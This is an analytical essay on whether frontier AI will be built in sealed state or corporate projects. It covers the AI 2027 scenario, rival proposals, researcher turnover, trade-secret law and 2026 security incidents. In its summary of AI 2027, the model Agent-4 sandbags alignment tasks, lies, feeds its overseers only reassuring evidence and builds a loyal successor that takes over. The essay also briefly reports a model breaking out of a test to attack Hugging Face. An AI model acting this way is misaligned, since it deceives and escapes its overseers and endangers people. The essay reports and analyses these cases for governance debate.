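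In AI 2027, Britain learns nothing about the model OpenBrain keeps in-house. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British AI Security Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as release outside the company, so the promise doesn't cover a model used only internally. Real agreements could have the same gap if they don't mention internal use.

In July, trailing American companies release models nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January. This commercial pressure leads OpenBrain to announce that it has achieved AGI and to sell Agent-3-mini, a weaker and much cheaper version of Agent-3. So even in this story, the company waits only about half a year before showing the public something far better than Agent-1. People can then guess that a stronger model exists, though they don't know how much stronger it is.

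In August the White House concludes that an intelligence explosion is under way. It orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and wiretaps the employees, which exposes the last spy. It shares limited access to Agent-3 with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also plans to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead is in danger. The government would take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 to 50 percent. AI 2027 says this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests that bringing them into the project might win them over.

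By this point OpenBrain's staff are subject to several of the controls on Aschenbrenner's list, including vetting and surveillance, but they still work for a private company with its own chief executive.

### Why OpenBrain can afford to lose people

Firing skilled researchers on security grounds should hurt a lab, because labs compete hard for these people and a dismissed researcher can take what they know to a competitor. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having AI do most of the research before the clearance rule takes effect.

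In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer thinking 30 times faster. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and somebody has to decide which ones to run. By June progress is ten times faster than it would be without AI, and most of the human staff have nothing useful to add, though the best researchers still have better judgment than the models about what to try next. Removing every human would halve the speed of research, so losing a small fraction of the staff in May is only "somewhat costly".

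Automation also makes the silo in AI 2027 easier to run. A lab that hardly needs new researchers doesn't have to tell recruits what it is working on, and it has fewer people who understand the newest methods well enough to pass them on. Whether real automation would make secrecy easier depends on how much of the research AI can take over.

AI 2027 gives two reasons for caution. First, OpenBrain forms its silo in January, when it still depends on its human researchers, and China steals the weights the following month. Dismissals that do the company little harm come only after Agent-3. Second, the staff keep some power after their labor has lost most of its value. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests from employees.

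Replacing people with AI leaves OpenBrain with fewer people who could leak, but the company has to trust an AI that it can't check. By September, its newest model, Agent-4, runs much of its cybersecurity, because Agent-4 is a better hacker than any human and OpenBrain is afraid of Chinese infiltration. Agent-4 is also secretly working against the company.

### A leak, a committee and two endings

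In September, Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds the first signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added, as if they had been doing them badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. OpenBrain's alignment researchers write an internal memo about these results, and in October a whistleblower gives it to the *New York Times*.

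The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time nine months after OpenBrain formed the silo. The company had fired people in May partly to prevent such a disclosure. Congress issues subpoenas. America's allies realize they have seen only obsolete models, and European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI.

The government responds by expanding its contract again. The new contract creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 when DeepCent is only two months behind, and the scenario's two endings differ in how it votes.

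In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The company and the committee remain formally in charge, but Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials almost always approve what it recommends. Agent-5 and the Chinese AI later combine their interests in a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030. The committee's access to every secret gives no protection once an AI prepares most of the information the members see.

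In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they can no longer coordinate easily. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives the project five times as much expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down. Safety improves in this ending because OpenBrain lets more people in, which it does under public pressure that began with the leak.

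The delay costs OpenBrain its lead, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable. In November, while DeepCent is still catching up, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. AI 2027 calls this a form of soft nationalization. It works because the companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and many of their employees join the merged project. The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All members must approve changes to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with it.

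Voters learn much less. The President announces superhuman AI in May 2028, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of it. When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President describes the committee only vaguely, as national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to be in control. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts that. The committee is the closest American equivalent in *AI 2027* to Aschenbrenner's merged national project, but executives still hold about half the seats.

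### The state-run project is in China

China's government closes off the country's AI research before OpenBrain closes off its own. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader decides to nationalize it. Companies first share ideas, and by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers. Within about a year, the best researchers have all joined a group led by DeepCent. The government builds them a huge data center with secure housing and offices at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and sends it more than 80 percent of the country's new AI chips.

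In AI 2027, China merges its AI companies because it has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind OpenBrain. Having several companies solve the same problems separately would waste computing power and time. After the merger, the Chinese companies share their work with each other but become more secretive toward everyone else. By contrast, an American lab in the story hides its methods from competitors in the same city, even though employees of the rival labs share apartments.

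By February 2027 the Tianwan site has no outside network connections and separates its own teams from one another. When the United States attacks DeepCent's computers in retaliation for the theft, it does no serious immediate damage. But the site also gives attackers a single target. In the slowdown ending, American attacks and the precautions against them slow Chinese research by about 25 percent, and later by 40 percent. Most of the leaks in the story are of American secrets. American methods reach Beijing for years, but nobody leaks a Chinese memo to a newspaper.

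### How much weight the story can bear

*AI 2027* is a forecast, and the AI Futures Project says its goal was to predict accurately. Its writers drafted the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would probably happen next, then threw the draft away and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation in assigned roles, and got comments from more than 100 people. A story written this way has to specify who attends which meeting, which makes it useful for thinking about secrecy but doesn't make each detail likely. For example, the writers say they aren't at all confident about the type of defense contract and chose one to be concrete.

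AI 2027 says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The silo forms in January 2027, so everything in the story about closure on the American side falls in the less well-grounded period.

When AI 2027 came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they made their median for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding a year and a half later. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligence somewhat before 2030, while his colleague Thomas Larsen's median was 2030. Later dates give legislators and competitors more time to react, but they don't affect the mechanism much, because the silo depends on AI automating research, whenever that happens.

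A more hostile reading is that *AI 2027* reads like a business plan for OpenAI. The leading American company sounds like OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. In the slowdown ending, the government closes that company's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and chips. The American AI can be made safe while the Chinese one can't, so safety and an American victory look like the same goal. On this reading, the race with China is so prominent that readers will miss the warning about a small group taking power.

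Defenders of the scenario reply that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and that the story would work as well with another company in front. The competitors' leaders join the merged project and fight for control of it, so they haven't simply lost. The AI Futures Project had also denied from the start that it was mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, writing that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

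The denial settles what the writers intended, but officials may have read the paper differently. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer fits the complaint about the race, but he also treated a pause as a real option, which the scenario's writers would presumably count as progress.

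*AI 2027 Response* argues that other American labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, would probably remain serious competitors, and that their political influence would complicate nationalization. The slowdown ending avoids this problem by having all five trailing companies give in at once. The AI Futures Project has since accepted part of this criticism. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. With a gap that small, a company that held back its best model for six months would soon be selling a worse product than its competitors.

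### A plan that relies on openness

Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-authors went further in "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026). Like *AI 2027*, it tells its story year by year, but it recommends a course of action and assumes that governments follow it. On the default path, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. On the recommended path, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States then makes a deal with China. The two countries become very open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040.

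Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he wants to avoid a race run by a few people because it could concentrate power, which is his biggest worry after loss of control of the AI. A chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences, he said, might be able to take over the country. He also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the plan before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home could come first and would make a deal more likely.

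The table sets Plan A beside the closed projects, with the two endings of *AI 2027* and its Chinese side in separate rows.

| Scenario | Who builds | Who knows | How news gets out | What triggers closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | The government with merged labs and cloud companies | A few hundred core researchers, senior officials, some in Congress | Public spending reveals the project; spies may take its methods | Officials accept that AGI is close, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or a spy scandal |
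| *AI 2027*, OpenBrain through the race ending | One private company, later with an oversight committee | At first about 250 people, plus spies | Theft, a weaker public model, a whistleblower | The company keeps a dangerous and useful model for itself |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain merged with five competitors | The committee and its staff, hundreds of researchers | The President announces superhuman AI | America's lead shrinks and the President merges the labs |
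| *AI 2027*, Chinese side | A state-directed group led by DeepCent | Party leaders and researchers at a sealed site | No public leak in the story | China is short of chips and falling behind |
| "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026) | Developers in both countries, under a US–China deal | Each country can follow the other's research | Disclosure is part of the deal | None; openness is meant to prevent a race |

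## The case that frontier AI will stay in commercial hands

Many people accept that AI will matter enormously for national security but doubt that it will end up hidden in a government project or inside a company. Some predict that governments will find a takeover costly and unnecessary. Others recommend against a takeover because they think it would be dangerous, whether or not it is likely. These positions are easy to confuse because people who dislike an outcome often argue that it won't happen, much as Aschenbrenner argues for the outcome he predicts.

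### Electricity or a bomb

One reply to Aschenbrenner is that frontier AI could stay in commercial hands even if he is right that investment in AI will keep growing steeply, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military power. Electricity also spread fast and gave a great advantage to the countries that had it, and every tank and missile factory runs on it. Yet the American government never moved the country's electrical engineers to a secret site. It buys power, as it buys steel and computers, and often it isn't the largest customer.

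A state can leave such industries alone because it can keep its secrets in the last few steps of production. Knowing how a power station works, for example, doesn't help a spy build a B-2 bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees much of the supply chain and is the only buyer. Private companies build the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, and much of the supply chain for both is open, even though their blueprints get the same protection that Aschenbrenner writes AGI secrets will deserve.

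The Pentagon funded the forerunner of the internet, and postwar Britain owned its whole electricity industry. These cases count against the idea that general technologies stay in private hands. They count less against the idea that such technologies stay open, because neither government kept the technology to itself.

The comparison's relevance to AI depends on how much work it takes to get from a trained model to a military result. In 2024 it seemed to take a lot. Aschenbrenner himself called the models of the time "hobbled". On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the problems alone and 14 to 23 percent with the tools and instructions of Devin, an AI programming agent. The company that sold Devin didn't need to own the underlying model. An army could likewise add classified data and tools to a commercial model and keep only those additions secret.

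The best reply is that training the model is the step that is hard to copy. It takes an enormous computing cluster, while a few engineers can build a good agent in months. An enemy who steals the weights can skip the training and supply its own military data. With nuclear weapons, the hard step was making the fissile material, so governments concentrated their controls there. By the same reasoning, they would guard the weights, and perhaps the training methods too.

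Models also need less help to do damage than they did in 2024. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. He describes Anthropic's best systems as cyberweapons and compares AI with tanks, missiles and supercomputers, which states absorbed and locked down. But private companies built most American tanks and supercomputers, and the state mainly controlled who could have them. The bomb is now the better comparison for hacking, at least, but for most other military purposes, such as building drones, a model is still one input among many. This is difficult for a government because the same weights can serve as both a weapon and an input.

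### Money and timing

A sealed project would also have no customers. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that labs earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He adds that the companies building data centers are counting on selling to the whole world, and that nobody is building $100 billion data centers to serve whichever 100 companies the government approves. Aschenbrenner's answer is that Congress will spend trillions. It might, but most of its members would have to agree with him first.

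In an appendix to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether Western AGI projects will inevitably merge. It argues that high training costs need not force a merger, because two projects that split the revenue equally can both cover their costs as long as the total is more than double what one of them spends. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

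Another reason is that a lab whose AI improves itself might pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought thinks the government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. A government might not choose these policies, so they show only that a single winner is avoidable. Selling weights to more companies would also give spies more targets.

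A government takeover might come too late. If officials are convinced only when an AI can do AI research, several other companies may be months away from the same result, and seizing the leading company would gain the government perhaps a year. If AI instead took over large amounts of office work years before it learned to do research, the government would have both a warning and the time to take control of the big data centers.

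### An open program like Apollo

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) responds to the Commission's recommendation for a Manhattan Project-like program by arguing that the Apollo moon program is a better model. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. But Apollo was civilian and public, and its guidance and propulsion technology proved useful well beyond the moon landings.

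They want the government to fund things that a weapons project would neglect, such as research into alternatives to the transformer and local offices that help small businesses adopt AI. In their view a country gains most by using AI widely, which requires public trust. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared invisible radiation. This is weak evidence about secrecy, since people might have feared radiation just as much if the Manhattan Project had been public.

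Chessen and Martell predict that trying to lock up AGI knowledge "will likely fail", because AI methods have spread quickly around the world since the transformer appeared in 2017. But Google published the transformer, so its spread is weak evidence of what happens to methods that a lab tries to hide. Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft, so even their open program would keep some weights secret.

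An open AI program would not rule out a secret one alongside it. While NASA televised the Apollo launches, the National Reconnaissance Office ran US spy satellites, and the government didn't acknowledge that the office existed until 1992.

### One project or several

Forethought's analysis is mainly about whether merging the Western labs would be a good idea. A merger would end the race between them, though regulation might also slow that race, and teams inside one project could still compete. A merger would also end some useful competition, because separate labs have reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

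Pooling American computing power in a government project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time to pause once the models became dangerous. However, China might merge its own labs in response, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to pause.

On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks. If it grew large enough, it might give spies more people and buildings to target than the separate labs combined. Forethought concludes that a merger would help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive. The point about size depends on the project outgrowing the labs it replaced. With the same number of people and machines, one set of software should be easier to check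 than three.

Forethought's biggest concern is that a merged project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose abuses, and no commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several labs could, because those labs would have to share the president's attention. Someone inside might secretly train the AI to serve a particular person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. The government could set rules against this, or let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But officials can drop such policies when they become inconvenient, without the risk of losing customers that pushes companies to keep selling good products.

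Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It would change its mind if several labs proved impossible to secure, or if someone designed a single project with convincing limits on its power. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for time to work on safety, which is roughly the trade-off in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

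### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Bostrom proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The companies would follow safety rules set by their host government, which would promise not to seize them. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Bostrom thinks this would give them a share of the profits and some votes, and so slightly less reason to race. He also thinks the present situation is close to his model, so his paper is partly an argument for keeping things as they are.

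Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared a project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, which is slightly lower but still extremely unequal. The comparison works better for money than for control, because in his own example some shares carry 1,000 votes and could go to founders, while an ordinary share carries one.

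Bostrom compares AGI companies to Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The American government typically owns no part of such companies but controls them closely. It is their main customer, issues their security clearances, limits what they can tell foreigners, and places inspectors in their plants. Aschenbrenner uses the same comparison for his project, so the two disagree less about who will own the labs than about whether to merge them, move their staff and let foreigners invest.

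Bostrom's proposal is weakest in how it would protect investors. He expects governments to be tempted to seize an AGI company, since it might make huge profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. To deter this, he suggests spreading data centers across several countries. Foreign governments might even hold cryptographic keys, and the data centers would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. But each extra site would also have to be defended against spies. Bostrom recognizes this problem and says that companies should disperse data centers only as far as security allows, and that the government could insist on vetting technical staff.

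His model is also compatible with a single AGI company whose competitors the government suppresses. That company would still be commercial, but this arrangement would have few of the benefits that Forethought sees in having several labs.

### Two warnings from 2026

Adam Thierer objects to government ownership of AI companies because he thinks governments are bad at choosing technologies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies and the smaller stakes that Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owned stakes in AI companies, officials would start deciding which companies and technical approaches deserve support.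 He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His argument is about what the government should do, and the proposals he lists suggest that it may do otherwise.

Ball is concerned about secrecy itself. In June 2026, shortly before he joined OpenAI, he discussed a new government program for testing models before release, run mainly by intelligence agencies under largely classified rules. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he fears that officials will restrict models the public doesn't know exist. He compares society to a computer with many processors, and argues that millions of people will work out how to handle a new capability better than about 20 officials, most of whom don't know much about AI. He also thinks a government monopoly on frontier AI would threaten civil liberties under any president.

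Ball also predicts that the government won't commandeer computing power. He accepts that the president could use the Defense Production Act to do so, and he sees a hint in the Action Plan that the military could take over the country's data centers in a crisis. But he thinks the state and the labs need each other, and that if every bank, university and industry depends on AI, they will all have a reason to oppose a seizure. His new job gives him an interest in this conclusion, though he also expects labs to make the most consequential decisions about their models before any public release, so he doesn't claim that private ownership will keep the public informed.

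### If private labs can't keep out spies

Aschenbrenner's claim that no private lab can protect itself against a determined state is a serious objection to all of these proposals. If he is right, China would easily get the results of an open program or a competitive market, and the United States would keep power dispersed at home but lose its lead over China.

Forethought argues that the government can provide strong security to several labs or require them to pay for it. There is little evidence on whether that would be enough, and the SL5 task force left open whether labs can vet their staff without the government. But defense contractors already keep classified designs on private premises with cleared staff, and cleared people at a government site leaked the Manhattan Project's bomb design.

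The threat of espionage is therefore a good argument for much more government involvement in security, but a weaker one for merging the labs. It does make openness riskier. A lab that seriously tried to keep out Chinese intelligence would be quite different from today's labs, even with the same shareholders.

### Control without a takeover

An intermediate position is that the government will take control gradually. *Soft Nationalization* calls existing predictions of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", partly because the industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding. It predicts that American officials will use one policy tool after another as their worries grow, and take full ownership only as a last resort. It explicitly doesn't advocate this course.

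Proponents of this view argue that a government can get what it wants from AI, such as military access and a way to keep the technology from China, without running a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that this kind of nationalization has already begun through equity stakes, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power.

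These tools affect secrecy differently. A government that buys shares gets a claim on profits and has little need to hide anything. Kalash wants such shares to carry few or no votes and to be held in a separate public fund, because he worries that a government will be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. Procurement can make part of a lab's work secret, as when staff with clearances adapt a model for a classified task while everyone else continues as before.

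Access rules affect the public most directly, because they determine who can use a model and when. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (July 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received government approval before wide release. Fried describes temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The public may be unable to use a model under such rules but still knows it exists, whereas the kind of testing Ball worries about could hide a model's existence as well.

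This position is hard to prove wrong, which is its weakness. If every subsidy and contract counts as a step toward nationalization, then most large industries are partly nationalized. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Aschenbrenner's forecast is similarly loose, and a large enough collection of contracts and access rules could fit both his forecast and this position.

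A series of small steps could also produce a sealed project that nobody decided to create. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as the start of a longer struggle over control. OpenBrain's defense contract grows in a similarly gradual way in *AI 2027*.

### Where the sides part

Nearly everyone here, apart from Thierer, expects or wants the government to have a large role. Their remaining disagreements are narrower and partly testable.

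| Disputed point | Case for a secret project | Case against | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone contain the knowledge? | Yes, but only with a state's powers to vet, monitor and punish | Chessen and Martell think locking it up will probably fail; Forethought thinks the state could secure several labs | A lab keeps an important method secret for years, or loses one despite strict security |
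| How long does a lead last? | Years, if the secrets hold | Ball gives a lab a few months before competitors catch up | The gap between the best models and their competitors widens or closes, especially once AI does most AI research |
| Does government control bring secrecy? | Yes, because the core team moves to a secure site | Equity and ordinary contracts leave most of a lab's work as public as before | Officials start to classify what models can do, or that they exist |

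The answers affect one another. If methods will leak within months no matter what, a secret project would give up customers and outside scrutiny for very little benefit. If secrets can be kept and a lead lasts for years, the government has a much stronger reason to take control, and the leading company has a stronger reason to hide its work before that happens.

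## Can a lab keep secret what its staff know?

The simplest way for knowledge to leave a frontier lab is for a researcher to resign and join a competitor, which is legal. The researcher still remembers which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed.

Staff in California can easily take what they know to a competitor. Courts there refuse to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after they leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. They can pay people to stay and sue those who take documents, but they can't forbid anyone to work for a competitor. British courts will enforce a non-compete that they consider reasonable, so Google DeepMind has more control over its staff in London. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes as well as very high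 pay to try to keep their researchers.

### Who leaves and where they go

The venture capital firm SignalFire looked at people the labs had hired between 2021 and early 2023. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, as were 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic would have lost about 11 percent of these hires a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. The figures don't show how many of those who left knew anything important or went to a competitor.

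More recently, the data company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that 60 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

DeepMind was still hiring about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025. That ratio partly reflects how fast Anthropic has grown, though it may also reflect loyalty. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, and at that pace about 60 percent of them would have been there for less than a year. Even a lab that loses almost nobody can have trouble keeping secrets if it must keep sharing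 them with new staff.

Some of the people who move are very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's main AI model, Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper left for Anthropic. He had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Shazeer's move probably matters more for secrecy about language models, because he knew how Google was building a product that competes directly with OpenAI's, and DeepMind had already published how AlphaFold2 works.

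Others leave to start competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to launch the startup Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, also left, according to Nolan. His London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. When new companies can raise that much, a lab can't rely on the cost of computing power to keep its former researchers from competing with it.

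Recruiters have also become more aggressive. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who had all the secrets in their head. A year later, an American company, Meta, was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as nine figures, according to reports mentioned in Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Mark Zuckerberg made some of Meta's offers personally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them. OODA Loop says he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

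A lab that restricts publishing to protect its methods may drive away some of the people who know them. In 2025 DeepMind made it harder for its researchers to publish and delayed some sensitive papers by six months so that competitors couldn't use them. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. The timing fits, but the current and former employees Nolan interviewed also blamed low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

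### What trade-secret law can do

American law gives labs some protection. It treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Nobody may take, disclose or use such information without permission. But a competitor may use an idea that it works out for itself, and people who change jobs may use their general skills. For a researcher, the difference between a skill and a secret can be hard to define. For example, someone who knows that a training method fails at large scale will avoid it at their next job without telling anyone why.

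The best-known attempt to use this law against a frontier lab failed. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that eight employees had taken confidential information, including source code for xAI's chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself".

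In June she dismissed the revised version for good. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* explains that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI never plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

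The ruling shows how hard it is to hold the employees' new employer responsible, because the former employer has to describe what happened inside a competitor, usually before it has any right to see that competitor's documents. The ruling doesn't establish that the employees took nothing. Apple and OpenAI have also been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files.

Prosecutors had more success against an individual, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose thefts Aschenbrenner used as an example of poor security. Ding took more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023 while he had ties to two technology companies in China. The pages covered designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He also took methods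 for building and running a computing cluster. None of the accounts of his trial mention model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and seven counts of economic espionage, each with a maximum of 15. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence didn't prove Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some later news stories still say Ding stole the files for China.

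On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

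People who steal from private companies already face the threat of prison, which Aschenbrenner counts among a government project's advantages, but Ding's case shows that the punishment can be fairly mild. Prosecutors could prove what Ding did because he copied files to his own account. A researcher who explains the same design from memory leaves much less evidence.

### What has actually got out

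Three incidents from 2026 show how differently the parts of a lab's work are exposed.

In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They then reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository holding most of its code. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that anyone with access to this code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The break-in therefore exposed some of OpenAI's methods. OpenAI says that the repository doesn't contain model weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. Hacktron told OpenAI what it had found, so the information may not have gone any further, but a spy could have used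 the same route without reporting it.

In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. If so, it may have learned about both methods and capabilities. Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic user account records, and neither company mentioned model weights. Both accounts could be true, since a company can confirm part of what an intruder saw without discussing the rest.

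Also in October, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device found in an executive conference room, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. According to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet ministers there, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI company in the country. If the allegations are true, he was mainly after OpenAI's plans. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and, in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, points out that the charge is illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government.

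So methods and plans are at risk even from people with modest resources, while no public account of these incidents describes an outsider getting the weights. This fits the view, shared by Aschenbrenner and the RAND researchers, that ideas are harder to protect than a large file. But this evidence relies partly on what the companies say about their own systems.

Leaks to the press are mostly about how a lab behaves rather than how its models work. The people who described OpenAI's code repository to reporters were complaining about its security, and their account would not help a competitor train a better model. Details of OpenAI's staff training on avoiding leaks have also reached the press. Mint describes a scenario in which a stranger at a playground turns out to be a spy, and instructions to wipe whiteboards in case someone has bribed or threatened the cleaners. People seem more willing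 to tell reporters about their employer's behavior than about its technology, and reporters have more use for stories about behavior. News stories therefore reveal little about how often technical secrets reach competitors.

### Speaking out on purpose

Some employees disclose information openly because they think the public should know it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most from OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. They also asked for a way to report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets even when staff criticize them in public.

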